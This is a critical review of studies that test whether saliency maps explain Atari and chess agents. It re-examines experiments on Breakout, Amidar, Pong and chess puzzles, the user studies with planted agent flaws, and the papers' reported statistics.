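Under this scheme, taking a piece off a chessboard is often a fat-hand edit. For their own experiments they wanted semantics-preserving edits, so they changed the game state in Toybox and let the game draw the new screen. They trained all their agents with A2C, a close relative of the A3C used by Greydanus and colleagues. The agents played Breakout and Amidar, a game like Pac-Man in which the player covers a grid of passages while avoiding enemies. They then made gradient, blur and object maps of the same edited states.

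### Moving the tunnel in Breakout

In the original Breakout frame, the tunnel through the bricks is strongly salient and the paddle is on the right. Atrey and colleagues shifted the bricks sideways. The tunnel became less salient when they moved it left and more salient when they moved it right. Since this might only reflect the tunnel's distance from the paddle, they also moved the ball and paddle to the far left, and they tried mirror images. The saliency still did not follow the tunnel. They concluded that the tunnel's apparent effect depended heavily on its position on the screen.

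They show this in figures and give no statistical test. Shifting only the bricks is also questionable by their own standards, because it changes how far the ball must travel to reach the gap and perhaps which move is best. The mirror image is a fairer test, but they describe mirroring the objects' positions, and a true mirror image would also reverse the ball's direction of travel.

### Editing the score in Amidar

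The score displayed on the Amidar screen was often as salient as the player's figure. Atrey and colleagues suggested that the agent might be using the score to track its place in a memorised route. Amidar is deterministic, so the same score could reliably correspond to the same place.

They edited the displayed score in four ways and recorded 50 samples over the first 1,000 steps of a game. All four edits reduced the agent's reward to some degree, typically because it died early, yet the saliency of the score stayed close to its usual pattern. For each edit, they then correlated the change in reward with the change in saliency:

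| Edit to the displayed score | Object map | Blur map | Gradient map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reset to 0 every 5 to 20 steps | 0.274 | −0.10 | not given |
| Random number from 1 to 200 every 5 to 20 steps | 0.142 | −0.02 | 0.281 |
| Fixed at one number from 0 to 200 | 0.041 | −0.02 | 0.286 |
| Starts at 3,000 and drops by 1 to 20 at each step | 0.119 | −0.09 | 0.261 |

These correlations are weak, with even the largest accounting for only about 8% of the variation. Atrey and colleagues write that all but one were statistically insignificant for the object maps, but their table gives p-values below 0.001 for every edit except the fixed score. This discrepancy matters less than it might seem, because the p-values match a calculation that treats the 1,000 steps as independent observations, and consecutive steps of a game are far from independent. They also set saliency to zero and froze the reward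 once the agent had died, which may have produced some correlation by itself.

Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are not enough to determine an agent's behaviour, because agents that played very differently had similar maps. That seems right, but their experiment supports the maps more than their overall conclusion suggests. The score was salient, and the agent played worse when they changed it, so the agent's choices did depend on the score, as the maps implied. The maps could not show how the agent used the score. The agent may have used it to find its place in a route, as Atrey and colleagues proposed, or the network may have reacted badly to scores that had never occurred at that stage in training, such as 3,000 at the start of a game.

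### Near and distant enemies

From watching the Amidar maps, Atrey and colleagues also thought that enemies were more salient near the player, which suggested that the agent had learned to spot nearby enemies and avoid them. They tested this idea by measuring the saliency of five enemies and their distance from the player over 1,000 frames of normal play, and then by moving salient enemies closer or further away.

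In normal play, the object maps showed little sign that saliency changed with distance. The slopes (the change in saliency per unit of distance) lay between −0.008 and 0.004. One enemy was somewhat more salient when near, with a correlation of −0.275, and another was slightly less salient when near, with a correlation of 0.119. The table also gives −0.298 for a third enemy, but the p-value beside it, 0.35, fits a correlation of −0.030, so −0.298 is probably a misprint. When the experimenters moved the enemies, the slopes ranged from −0.033 to 0.013, and none was statistically distinguishable from zero.

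Atrey and colleagues report the same lack of correlation for the other two kinds of map, but their appendix doesn't quite support this. On the blur maps in normal play, all five enemies tended to be more salient when they were closer, with correlations from −0.19 to −0.32. A viewer who thought nearby enemies looked brighter would have been right, although distance explained at most a tenth of the variation. Moving the enemies had a detectable effect for only one of the five, the one with the most data (correlation −0.126, p = 0.01). The gradient results are unusable as printed, because every slope, correlation and p-value for the moved enemies is zero, and a correlation of exactly zero would have a p-value of 1.

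The cautious conclusion is that distance had at best a very weak effect on saliency, as Atrey and colleagues also say in their note to the main results. The impression of a strong link came from the observers.

### Does a failed reading condemn the map or the reader?

From these three cases, Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are "an exploratory tool", able to suggest hypotheses but not confirm them. Their evidence covers only two games and one agent design, and they call their choice of model arbitrary. They picked their hypotheses by watching episodes and noting behaviours that were atypical, interesting or popular, so the results can't show how often readings fail in general. They also didn't test the agents behind the published claims. Greydanus and colleagues described a Breakout agent with memory, while Atrey and colleagues examined one without it. They note that their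 method would not suit repeated edits on agents that can remember them.

A few clear failures are enough to support their more modest conclusion, that a plausible reading can be wrong. They also make the stronger claim that maps "cannot be trusted to reflect causal relationships" between concepts and behaviour. The Amidar score is a difficult case for that claim because the map pointed to a real cause.

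The Breakout result is harder to interpret than it looks. Atrey and colleagues reason that if the agent has learned about tunnels, its saliency should stay the same wherever the tunnel is. But if the agent nearly always dug on one side during training, it may have learned something much narrower, such as sending the ball towards a particular corner once the bricks there are gone. An accurate map of that agent should change when the tunnel moves, because the agent has no general concept of a tunnel.

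To tell whether the map or the reader was wrong, the experimenter needs to know what the agent did after the edit. If the agent kept sending the ball through the relocated tunnel when the tunnel was no longer salient, the map missed something. If it stopped aiming there, the map was accurate and the person who saw "aiming at tunnels" had overgeneralised. Atrey and colleagues' template includes a behaviour for this purpose, but they report only saliency in the Breakout study. The experimenter can also compare the map with the network directly, for example with an insertion test, which restores the most salient pixels first and tracks how the output recovers.

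The same doubt applies to the Amidar enemies. In a deterministic game, an agent can avoid enemies by following a safe route from memory, without reacting to them. If this agent did that, an enemy's distance should make no difference to its saliency, and the maps were again correct.

My own view would be that most of the blame in these cases falls on the readers.

 None of the three experiments caught an agent depending on something that the maps had left blank.

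### Later experiments on Pong and other games

A later study of Pong distinguishes more clearly between what a saliency map shows and what people infer from it. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, trained high-scoring agents that took the last four frames of the screen as input. The saliency maps highlighted the ball and both paddles, as a person would hope. Delfosse and colleagues then made the opponent's paddle invisible but left it in play, and the agent could no longer even catch the ball.

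The program moves the opponent's paddle up or down to follow the ball, so the height of that paddle is a good guide to the height of the ball. The agent had learned to use the opponent's paddle to position its own. This shortcut works well in the ordinary game, so the scores would not reveal it.

Hiding a paddle produces a screen the agent has never seen, and the agent might fail for that reason alone. Delfosse and colleagues also used a version in which the opponent stays visible but stops moving after it returns the ball. Each frame then looks like ordinary Pong, and only the link between the opponent's paddle and the ball is broken. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) explains that the program overwrites the opponent's position in the console's memory with its previous value whenever the ball is travelling towards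 the agent.

Blüml and colleagues say that the Pong maps mislead viewers into thinking the agent uses all the relevant objects properly. But the maps correctly highlighted the opponent's paddle, since the agent did depend on it. Viewers go wrong by assuming that the agent uses the paddle as a person would, to judge where the opponent can reach. Delfosse and colleagues more precisely criticize such maps for showing that something is important without showing why.

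Their result is also relevant to the kill shot. Greydanus and colleagues suspected that their Pong agent had overfitted to its opponent, and Delfosse and colleagues showed that theirs depended on the opponent. But the opponent's paddle was salient for the later agent and hardly at all for the earlier one, so the two agents may have relied on the opponent in different ways. Freezing the earlier agent's opponent would test Greydanus and colleagues' suspicion directly.

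Blüml and colleagues extended this approach beyond two games and one agent. They released HackAtari, a collection of more than 224 altered versions of Atari games, and tested several kinds of agent on about 30 of these versions across 17 games. They concentrated on changes that make a game easier or leave it about as hard, because a lower score on a harder game would prove little. In Freeway, where a chicken must cross a busy road, they stopped all the cars. In Space Invaders, they moved the shields sideways by as little as one pixel. Every kind of agent lost a significant part of its score over the whole set of altered versions tested, although one design, IMPALA, stayed above the human benchmark on average.

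They also recruited 128 people online to play 15 of the games, each with one change, and report that people kept up their performance on many of them. The comparison somewhat favours the humans because each had already played the original game for 25 to 30 minutes and may still have been improving.

Blüml and colleagues measured scores in these experiments and did not test whether saliency maps would have predicted the failures. But if, as their results suggest, agents of many designs do badly when familiar games change slightly, it is more likely that the Breakout agent had no general concept of a tunnel and that its lopsided maps were accurate.

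They also argue that altering the game is the *only* way to expose such shortcuts explicitly, which seems too strong. Greydanus and colleagues could see a planted shortcut on their maps. Delfosse and colleagues credit their discovery of the Pong shortcut to a different type of agent, which lists the objects on the screen and the relations between them, then chooses its move with a decision tree. A person can read the tree and see which relation the agent uses. Delfosse and colleagues then removed the opponent's position from the relations available to the agent, which forced it to rely on the ball.

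## Chess players solving puzzles with saliency maps

Puri and colleagues tested whether saliency maps help chess players find the best move. They gave players the maps and counted how many puzzles the players solved. This measures whether the maps are useful to other people, which a researcher can't learn just by looking at the maps.

### The experiment and its results

In the version of their paper subtitled *Understanding Agent Actions Using Focused Feature Saliency*, Puri and colleagues describe a study of fifteen players with Elo ratings between 1600 and 2000. Elo is the usual scale of chess strength, on which a player should score about 76% against an opponent rated 200 points lower. The players worked on ten puzzles with an average difficulty of 1800. A puzzle came either without a map or with one made by SARFA, Greydanus and colleagues' method, or Iyer and colleagues' method.

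| Map shown | Puzzles solved | Mean time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.67% | 77.53 s |
| SARFA | 72.41% | 52.95 s |
| Greydanus and colleagues | 37.48% | 60.23 s |
| Iyer and colleagues | 59.51% | 59.75 s |

Players who saw SARFA's maps solved 15.7 percentage points more puzzles than players with no map, and they were 24.6 seconds faster. Players who saw the maps of Greydanus and colleagues were 17.3 seconds faster than players with no map, but they solved 19.2 points fewer puzzles. Puri and colleagues observed that these maps often confused players by highlighting pieces irrelevant to the tactic. The maps of Iyer and colleagues, which highlight few pieces, made players 17.8 seconds faster but raised accuracy by only 2.8 points, and Puri and colleagues call them marginally better than no map.

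SARFA's 35-point lead over Greydanus and colleagues therefore overstates how much it helps. More than half of that lead arose because players did worse with the Greydanus maps than with no map. For a player deciding whether to switch SARFA's maps on, the relevant comparison is with no map.

Neither older method was made for chess, and Puri and colleagues implemented the Iyer method themselves. Any fault in that implementation could make SARFA look better by comparison.

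### Where the accounts of the study disagree

On their web page, Puri and colleagues describe a larger study, with "40 expert chess players" and 15 puzzles that each had one correct move. They may have expanded the study after writing up the version with 15 players and 10 puzzles. The web page gives no percentages, so the figures in the table come from the smaller study. "Expert" is generous if the 40 players had ratings similar to those in the smaller study. Most people would call a player rated 1600 to 2000 a good club player, and Puri and colleagues required ratings above 2200 for the experts in a separate exercise in the paper.

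The figures in the paper's introduction are hard to match to the table. There, Puri and colleagues claim that SARFA improves accuracy "by nearly 25%" and cuts the time taken by 31% "over existing approaches". Recalculating SARFA's advantage from the table gives these figures:

| SARFA compared with | Gain in accuracy, points | Gain in accuracy, relative | Reduction in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No map | 15.7 | 28% | 32% |
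| Greydanus and colleagues | 34.9 | 93% | 12% |
| Iyer and colleagues | 12.9 | 22% | 11% |

No row matches both claimed numbers. The 31% fits only the comparison with no map (31.7% before rounding), and showing no map isn't an existing approach. Compared with the two older methods, SARFA cut the time by only 11% or 12%.

No single comparison gives 25%. The figure may refer to SARFA's average lead over the two older methods, which is 23.9 points. If so, the sentence combines an accuracy gain over those methods with a time saving compared with having no map.

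The source of the puzzles is also unclear. The main text lists chess.com, but the appendix lists Lichess, as does the appendix of the conference version. The two sites rate puzzles on separate scales, so a rating of 1800 doesn't indicate quite the same difficulty on both.

The percentages are slightly odd. Fifteen players and ten puzzles make 150 answers, which is 37 or 38 per condition if Puri and colleagues divided them evenly. The 56.67% for no map could be 17 answers out of 30, and SARFA's 72.41% could be 21 out of 29. But no whole number of correct answers out of 150 or fewer gives 37.48%. That figure may be an average of the players' own percentages, or it may be a misprint. Either would change the calculation of the results' uncertainty.

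### How certain is the gain?

Puri and colleagues give no confidence intervals or significance tests. They also do not report how they allocated maps and puzzles to players, how many answers each condition received, what they told players about the maps, or whether the mean times include wrong answers. They list limitations in what SARFA can compute but none in the user study.

A rough calculation is still possible. If each condition received a quarter of the 150 answers, and the answers were independent, the standard error of the difference between SARFA and no map is

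√(0.724 × 0.276 / 37.5 + 0.567 × 0.433 / 37.5) ≈ 0.109

or about 10.9 points. A 95% confidence interval for the gain would then run from roughly −6 to 37 points. The gain could be large, but a study of this size can't rule out that SARFA's maps made no difference. If the 40 players and 15 puzzles mentioned on the web page produced the same percentages, each condition would have 150 answers. The standard error would then be about 5.4 points and the interval would run from 5 to 26.

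The answers were not independent, however, because each player gave several. The effect on the standard error depends on how conditions were assigned to players. If each of the fifteen players saw only one condition and gave all ten answers in it, the standard error grows by a factor of √(1 + 9ρ), where ρ is the correlation between two answers from the same player. A modest ρ of 0.1 would raise it from 10.9 to about 15 points.

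Differences in skill could easily produce such a correlation. If players and puzzles share a rating scale, then by the Elo formula a player rated 1600 should solve about 24% of puzzles rated 1800, and a player rated 2000 about 76%. With only about four players per group, one group could well be 80 rating points stronger than another by chance, which would raise its accuracy by about 11 percentage points.

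If each player instead saw all four conditions in a balanced order, differences in skill would largely cancel out and the first calculation would be more accurate. The paper describes the choice of map "for each puzzle", which fits this design somewhat better. The puzzles would still need balancing, because ten puzzles do not divide evenly among four conditions, and a few easy puzzles assigned to one method could make it look better than it is.

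The firmest result is that players did better with SARFA than with the maps of Greydanus and colleagues, by about three standard errors under the simple assumption. It is less certain that players did worse with those maps than with no map, a difference of about 1.7 standard errors.

### A hint or an explanation?

Even a precisely measured gain might not show that the maps explain the moves. Puri and colleagues computed each map for the move that Stockfish chose, and in a puzzle with one correct move, Stockfish's choice is almost certainly the answer. A map made from the solution could raise a player's score by narrowing the search, without conveying why the move works.

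One of the paper's example positions shows how much of the reason for a move a saliency map can leave out. White sacrifices the queen by capturing on h7. Black's king has to recapture, and White's rook then moves to h5 and gives checkmate, because White's bishop guards g6, the square the king would otherwise escape to. SARFA's map highlights the queen, the rook and the bishop, which gives a player a very good idea of where to look. But the map leaves out the king and the empty escape square, neither of which SARFA can mark, and it doesn't show the order of the moves. The explanation of why the sacrifice works comes from the text Puri and colleagues wrote beneath the picture.

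The strategist interviewed in The Gradient's *Reading the Tea Leaves*, who works with chess engines professionally, similarly complains that engines in general bring out the key points of a position but "never the actual key point itself". To find it, the interviewee has engines play many games from the same position and works out what the successful ones have in common, such as an exchange of queens. *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (2026) tries to automate that last step. It compares two candidate moves, looks for a chess idea that becomes true after one and not the other, and then checks whether the idea separates good positions from bad ones more widely. A saliency map has no equivalent of that check, because "the bishop on this square" does not carry over to other positions.

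A good reply to the objection is that seeing which pieces matter is part of understanding a tactic. In another example, Black gives up a rook on d4. White's queen is guarding a pawn on g2, to prevent checkmate, and a rook on a5. After White recaptures, Black's bishop can go to b4 and attack the queen and the rook together, and the queen cannot keep guarding both the pawn and the rook. Chess players call such a piece overloaded. Someone who knows this theme and sees the queen, the pawn and the rook highlighted may recognise it at once, and has then understood the position rather than guessed the move.

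Eye tracking gives this reply some support. In *Effect of visual attention on the outcome of a chess game*, Sukhorukov, Gostilovich and Phan recorded where 30 people looked while trying 15 puzzles, and found that successful players tended to focus on critical areas of the board. However, players may look at the right squares because they already understand the position, so directing a weaker player's eyes to the same squares might not produce the same understanding.

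SARFA's lead over the other two methods also doesn't show whether its maps explain the engine better or are just better hints for solving the puzzles. All three maps started from the same engine, so SARFA's advantage, if it is real, must come from which pieces it marks and not merely from the presence of a picture. Every number in the table is compatible with both accounts, and the study would have needed extra conditions to distinguish them.

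### Controls that would separate the two

The most informative addition would be a map that highlights only the piece that moves, which gives away much of the answer without giving any reason for it. Hand-and-brain chess uses a version of this hint, with one partner naming a type of piece and the other choosing a move with it. *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals* (2025) had an AI name the piece type for a human partner. If players shown only the moving piece solved as many puzzles as players shown SARFA's full map, the extra highlighted pieces would have added nothing to their scores. A clearly higher score with SARFA's map would mean that the extra pieces helped.

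An experimenter can also reverse this control by blanking out the moving piece and leaving the rest of the map. Parfenova (2026), in *Do Chess Explanations Reflect Model Decisions?*, did something close to this with written explanations that language models produced for 200 endgame puzzles. The move being explained was easy to recover from the full text. Most of that advantage disappeared once Parfenova removed the explicit hints about the move, and under the strictest masking the explanations added little to what the board already showed. Saliency maps may behave differently, but the result makes the hint objection to the chess study harder to dismiss without a test.

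People may also try harder or feel more confident when a computer appears to be helping them. A random map that highlights as many pieces as a real one would reproduce that effect without supplying any information. But it might also make people worse at the puzzles. In Parfenova's experiments, plausible explanations borrowed from other puzzles lowered the probability that a model gave to the correct move, and the maps of Greydanus and colleagues apparently had a similar effect on people. A random map is therefore a weak baseline for SARFA, and beating it would show only that SARFA's maps contain something relevant.

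Maps for wrong moves would be more revealing, and SARFA can already produce them. The paper's appendix has separate maps for the top three moves in one position. A pawn on g7 is salient for the queen move Qd4, which protects it, but not for the other two moves. An experimenter could show players the map for a tempting but inferior move. Players who treat the map as a pointer to the right move should tend to choose that move, while players who use it to examine the tactic might notice the flaw. It would be better still to show the maps for all three moves without saying which the engine prefers, because players would get the same kind of information without the presence of a map giving away the answer.

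These comparisons would need a larger study. If SARFA's full map beat the moving-piece map by 5 percentage points, a standard calculation suggests that a study would need about 1,300 answers in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, even before allowing for repeated answers from the same player. Forty players and fifteen puzzles would still be too few.

None of these controls measures what the player has learned, which requires a later test on new puzzles with no map. A player who used the map only as a hint should show no improvement on that test, while one who has understood why an overloaded queen is vulnerable should spot the next one more often.

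A study of Othello, a simpler board game, shows why success with help is a poor guide to unassisted performance. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), people played with an AI assistant and then did two puzzles alone, scored by their final number of discs. One participant first asked the assistant where to play, then typed "now?" for each of the next four messages. Such delegation may bring a high score in the assisted round, but according to the study, unassisted performance may suffer. A score for assisted puzzles can't distinguish this participant from one who asked the reasons for the moves.

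### Chess players taught with reasons

In two studies, chess players received an engine's recommended moves with reasons, and then took a test without the reasons. Both studies gave the reasons as sentences rather than saliency maps.

Das and Chernova (2020), in *Leveraging Rationales to Improve Human Task Performance*, generated their sentences from the chess engine Stockfish. At the time, Stockfish evaluated positions with a hand-built formula that combined over 100 factors, such as the number of moves available to a player and the danger to the king. Their program broke the evaluation into these factors, put them on a common scale using 120 sample positions, picked those with the greatest weight, and used a template to turn each into a sentence. A second version added facts from human experts, including checkmate, because the formula had no factor for it.

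Players practised endgames with at most twelve pieces over several days. Das and Chernova compared the two versions with two baselines that offered no reasons, measuring how often players won and how their moves ranked among the available ones. The version with expert knowledge significantly improved performance over both baselines, and Das and Chernova report that the improvement held without the rationales. The SARFA study lacks this kind of evidence. The result supports the idea that people can learn from reasons, since a hint about one position could hardly explain it.

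Some of the improvement may come from the experts, though. Das and Chernova single out the version with added human knowledge as the one that beat both baselines, so the study is weaker evidence that people learned anything from the engine's own factors. The sentences also don't faithfully describe how Stockfish chose its move, which depends heavily on search. Das and Chernova accept this and present the sentences as reasons a person can use, without claiming that they show how the engine works.

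Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) included the missing placebo condition in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*. They recruited people online who said they knew the basic rules of chess, and taught them about forks, in which one piece attacks two others, and pins, in which a piece cannot move without exposing something more valuable behind it. Participants tried up to ten practice puzzles. After a wrong move, everyone saw the recommended move. One group got no explanation, a second got a placebo with no useful information, such as "This move is the most advantageous", and a third got a useful explanation, such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn". Everyone then attempted five test puzzles without help.

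All three groups received the same recommended moves, so any difference between them on the test would come from the explanations. An equivalent study of saliency maps would show every group the correct move and give only some of them the map. Shymanski and colleagues had predicted that empty explanations would satisfy people about as much as useful ones, but that only the useful ones would improve play. They conclude that most explanations raise satisfaction whatever their quality, and that researchers should favour ones people can act on.

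The researchers describe the work as still in progress, and their measure of performance is awkward. A puzzle's score is the inverse of the geometric mean of the number of moves tried and the seconds taken, so someone who finds the two correct moves in 50 seconds scores the same as someone who finds them in 10 seconds after eight mistakes. Participants' ratings of their own chess skill did not correlate with performance, which might mean that the ratings were poor or that the score measured something other than chess skill. The researchers also wrote all the explanations themselves, so the experiment tests what a good explanation could do, not whether a program can produce one.

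A third study suggests that a correct hint can fail to help a player even in the game where they receive it. Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions*, point out that an engine picks the move that is best if the best follow-up is played, which a human player may not find. They trained models on a large collection of human games to estimate how well people do from each position, and recommended the moves with the best prospects for a human. In a study of 20 players and 600 games, these recommendations significantly improved the results of low- and mid-skill players. For high-skill players, they worked about as well as the engine's choices.

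A puzzle ends once the player finds the solution, so solving it doesn't show whether the player understood the tactic or was merely steered to the right piece by the saliency map. If the players in the SARFA study had continued from the solved position against a strong opponent, those who understood the tactic should have kept their advantage more often than those who didn't.

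## Spotting a flawed agent and predicting its next move

Two studies from 2018 gave people tasks about the agent rather than about the game, as the chess study had. Greydanus and colleagues asked students which of two Breakout agents had the sounder strategy, and Iyer and colleagues asked people to predict which way Ms. Pac-Man would turn. A map that misrepresents the agent should usually mislead people on such questions, so good answers would be some evidence that the maps are faithful as well as useful.

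### Planting a flaw

Greydanus and colleagues trained some agents with hint pixels at the top of each frame that encoded an expert's move, and called these agents "overfit". They trained control agents the same way but filled the hint pixels with random values, so these agents had to learn from the ball, the paddle and the bricks. They stopped training after three million frames, when all the agents scored at or above human level, and they could not tell the two kinds apart by watching them play.

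This is a rare test in which the correct answer is known. The hint pixels are informative for one agent and useless to the other, so the two agents' maps should differ at the top of the screen, and they did in all three games tested (Pong, Space Invaders and Breakout). In the 2017 workshop version of the paper, Greydanus and colleagues call the example "contrived" and say it was partly meant to check whether the maps were true to the agents.

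The training setup makes it very likely that the overfit agent uses the hints, but it doesn't show how heavily, or whether the agent also watches the ball. In some frames, its saliency map highlighted both the hints and the ball. Scrambling the hints during play and recording how far the score fell would have directly measured the agent's reliance on them, but Greydanus and colleagues report no such test.

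### Thirty-one students and two Breakout agents

They then surveyed 31 students at Oregon State University. Each student watched videos of the overfit agent and the control agent playing Breakout and answered multiple-choice questions, including one about which agent had the more robust strategy. The students then watched the same videos with saliency maps and answered again.

After seeing the saliency maps, 18 students (58.1%) correctly chose the control agent, up from 11 (35.5%) before. The number who chose the overfit agent fell from 15 (48.4%) to 8 (25.8%). The number who couldn't tell was five (16.1%) both times.

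Greydanus and colleagues give no significance test, and readers can't calculate one from the totals, which don't show how many students switched in each direction. If seven students switched to the control agent and nobody switched away from it, chance would produce such a one-sided result only about 1.6% of the time. If instead all 11 who first chose the control agent switched away and 18 others switched to it, the figure would be about 26%. The first case is probably closer to the truth, because students generally wrote that they had switched to the control agent after seeing that the other one attended mainly to "the green dots".

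The survey also asked what each agent primarily used to make its decisions. Without maps, 21 students (67.7%) thought the overfit agent relied on the ball. With maps, 21 said it relied on the hint pixels. Only 18 then called the control agent more robust, so at least three noticed the hints but didn't conclude that the overfit agent was less robust. They may still have read the map correctly. An agent that copies an expert plays well as long as the hints stay on the screen, so students have to imagine the hints disappearing to see why the strategy is fragile.

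For the control agent, the share of students who named the ball fell from 41.9% to 32.3% after they saw the maps. Greydanus and colleagues suggest this happened because the maps showed the agent tracking several objects. The right answer for the control agent isn't known, so the students' answers could have become more or less accurate.

Every student saw the plain videos first and the maps second, and no comparison group watched the plain videos twice, so some students may have changed their answers just because they were asked again. This weakness may matter less than it seems, because a second look at two agents that play almost identically shouldn't favour the control agent. A more serious limit is that the survey used one pair of agents in one game, with a flaw that suits saliency maps unusually well. The hints occupied a fixed strip that plays no part in Breakout, so students only had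 to notice a bright patch in the wrong place. Even so, 13 of the 31 did not pick the control agent.

### A flaw that is harder to see

Olson and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, ran a similar test with a subtler flaw and a different kind of explanation. They trained one Space Invaders agent normally and another with the part of the screen containing its own ship masked out. They tried several flaws before finding one that people couldn't spot by watching the agent play. An agent that saw half the screen played only in that half, and one that couldn't see bullets spent most of its time hiding under the barriers. Masking the barriers made no difference, because the agent learned where they were.

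Their explanations were counterfactual states, which are generated pictures of the screen, changed just enough that the agent would choose a different action. Participants saw the original screen, the changed screen, and a third picture highlighting the differences. The highlights copy the look of Greydanus and colleagues' saliency maps, but they mark where two pictures differ, not how much each region affects the agent's output. A second group saw the nearest matching frame from 25 million stored steps of play instead of the generated picture, with highlights made the same way.

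Each group had 30 people who were not experts in machine learning. They played the game for five minutes, watched both agents, and said which one had a malfunction. They then worked through 20 screenshots with explanations and answered again. In the table, a correct answer for the Breakout survey means choosing the control agent as the more robust one.

| Explanation | Correct, before and after | Wrong, before and after | Can't tell, before and after |
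|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency maps (Greydanus and colleagues) | 11, 18 | 15, 8 | 5, 5 |
| Generated counterfactuals (Olson and colleagues) | 17, 27 | 10, 2 | 3, 1 |
| Nearest stored frames (Olson and colleagues) | 19, 14 | 9, 9 | 2, 7 |

The second group provides a kind of comparison that the Breakout survey lacked. Both groups looked twice and saw highlights, but only the people with generated counterfactuals improved. Eighteen of them (60%) also identified the ship as what the agent couldn't see, compared with five (17%) in the other group. Nobody in either group had done so before the explanations.

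The printed statistics are less reliable than the counts. Olson and colleagues write that both kinds of explanation significantly improved identification, but correct answers fell from 19 to 14 with the stored frames. A standard comparison of the two groups' final answers, 27 correct against 14, gives a p-value of about 0.0003, so the main result doesn't depend on the printed statistics.

The study can't show whether saliency maps would have worked as well, because no group saw them, or saw the highlights alone. An accurate map of the flawed agent would leave the ship blank, since blurring something the agent never receives can't change its output. A viewer would have to notice a missing highlight over many frames, which seems harder than noticing an extra one. Olson and colleagues helped participants notice this kind of pattern. After the 20 screenshots, they showed each participant a chart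 of how often that participant had judged each agent to be attending to the ship, the aliens, the bullets and the barriers. Some participants credited the chart with their answer. The same aid might make saliency maps more useful.

### Faults that a map may not give away

The Pong agent that followed its opponent's paddle is an even harder case because its map looked right. *HackAtari* (2024), an earlier paper on the altered Atari games, also calls such maps misleading, but this is the researchers' own interpretation, not a finding from a user study.

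*Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) summarises a user study in which people used maps to look for four planted bugs in image classifiers that identify dog breeds. For three of the bugs (unfamiliar images, wrong labels and a scrambled final layer), people relied on the classifier's predictions rather than the maps. The exception was the fourth, a spurious correlation, where the classifier has learned to use an irrelevant cue that happens to accompany the right answer. Hint pixels are a similar fault, so the Breakout survey may have tested maps on the type of bug they reveal best.

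Greydanus and colleagues also looked for faults that nobody had planted, in agents that played worse than people. In Frostbite, where the player leaps between platforms, the saliency map highlighted the goal at the top of the screen rather than the platform the agent needed to land on. In the racing game Enduro, the map highlighted distant mountains rather than the car the agent should have avoided. They concluded that the agents were stuck on distractions. They left using such findings to guide the agents for future work, so it remains uncertain whether these distractions caused the bad play.

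Repairing the agent would be a stricter test of a diagnosis. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi (2021), in *Interactive Explanations*, asked 13 non-experts to repair a Super Mario Bros. bot on a level designed to make it fail at three points, though they used their own interactive system and not saliency maps. Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs*, propose to compare explanation methods, including saliency maps, in this way. A language model that writes code would receive a deliberately broken agent and one explanation method, and would try to fix the agent. The score is

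(performance after repair − broken performance) / (performance without the fault − broken performance)

A score of 0 means no improvement and a score of 1 means a full repair. Rachum and colleagues would subtract the score the language model gets with no explanation method, because the model may find the bug just by reading the code. They predict that at least one method will make repairs worse for at least one fault, by drawing attention to something true that isn't the cause.

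The August 2026 proposal has no results yet, and success for a language model may not carry over to people. Many of its planned faults would also be hard to find with a saliency map. In one, the agent's discount factor is 0.3 instead of 0.99, so delaying a reward by ten steps removes almost all its value instead of about a tenth. An accurate map might show that the agent ignores a distant treasure, but an engineer would still have to work out that the discount factor is the reason.

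### Matching maps to Ms. Pac-Man clips

Iyer and colleagues first tested a more basic ability, whether people can connect an object saliency map with what is happening in the game. They showed 40 people five-second clips of a trained Ms. Pac-Man agent, each played twice and ending just after an important turn. Participants then saw three frames of object maps, from before, during and after the decision, and judged whether the maps belonged to the clip. In half of the 20 trials, the maps came from a different clip in which Ms. Pac-Man was in the same area but moved differently.

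Participants were right 61.0% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. With 40 people and a standard deviation of 14 points, this is clearly better than chance, but it amounts to about 12 correct answers out of 20 instead of 10. Accuracy rose from 56.5% in the first ten trials to 65.5% in the last ten, which Iyer and colleagues call a learning effect. However, everyone saw the trials in the same order, so the later clips may have been easier. The paper gives p = 0.04 for the rise, but its reported t value of 3.10 corresponds to a p of about 0.004.

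Iyer and colleagues also report an area of 0.81 under the ROC curve, which plots correct "match" answers against false ones as the threshold for calling a pair a match varies. They scored each clip by the percentage of participants who answered "match", so the area describes the group and not a typical member. If someone picks one matching clip and one non-matching clip at random, the matching clip has the higher percentage about 81% of the time. This is much higher than 61% because pooling 40 answers removes much of the individual error. The equivalent area for one person's yes-or-no answers would average 0.61.

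The task tests whether people can read a map, which they must be able to do before a map can explain anything to them, but not whether they understand the agent's choice. The three map frames also show where the objects are and how they move, so a participant could match the positions of the ghosts and pellets and ignore the shading. Repeating the task with maps that have the right objects but shuffled shading would show how much the saliency scores contributed.

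### Predicting the next turn

The second task required more understanding. Participants watched a new clip that stopped when Ms. Pac-Man had to choose a direction. Half of them then saw three screenshots leading up to the choice, and the other half saw object maps of the same three frames. Both groups predicted the agent's move, circled the objects they thought had influenced it, and explained their answer. There were ten test scenes.

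The map group predicted 58.0% of the moves correctly and the screenshot group 56.5%. The standard deviations of 12.8 and 10.4 points imply a 95% confidence interval for the difference of roughly −6 to 9 points. The maps may have helped slightly, but a large average benefit on these scenes is unlikely. Iyer and colleagues don't report how many directions were open in each scene, so it is hard to know how much better than guessing either group did.

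This result is disappointing, especially as the maps may have contained a clue to the answer. Iyer and colleagues' method measures how each object affects the Q-value of the agent's chosen action, so a map of the decision frame depends on the move participants were trying to predict. Gyevnar and Towers (2025) point out in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* that a fair test of next-action prediction cannot use explanations that include the next action.

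On the other hand, the map group did as well as the screenshot group without seeing the screenshots, which show the walls and make it obvious which object is which. Iyer and colleagues suggest that the two kinds of picture provide complementary information and that longer training might have helped the map group. Someone debugging an agent would normally have both pictures, but no group in the experiment saw both.

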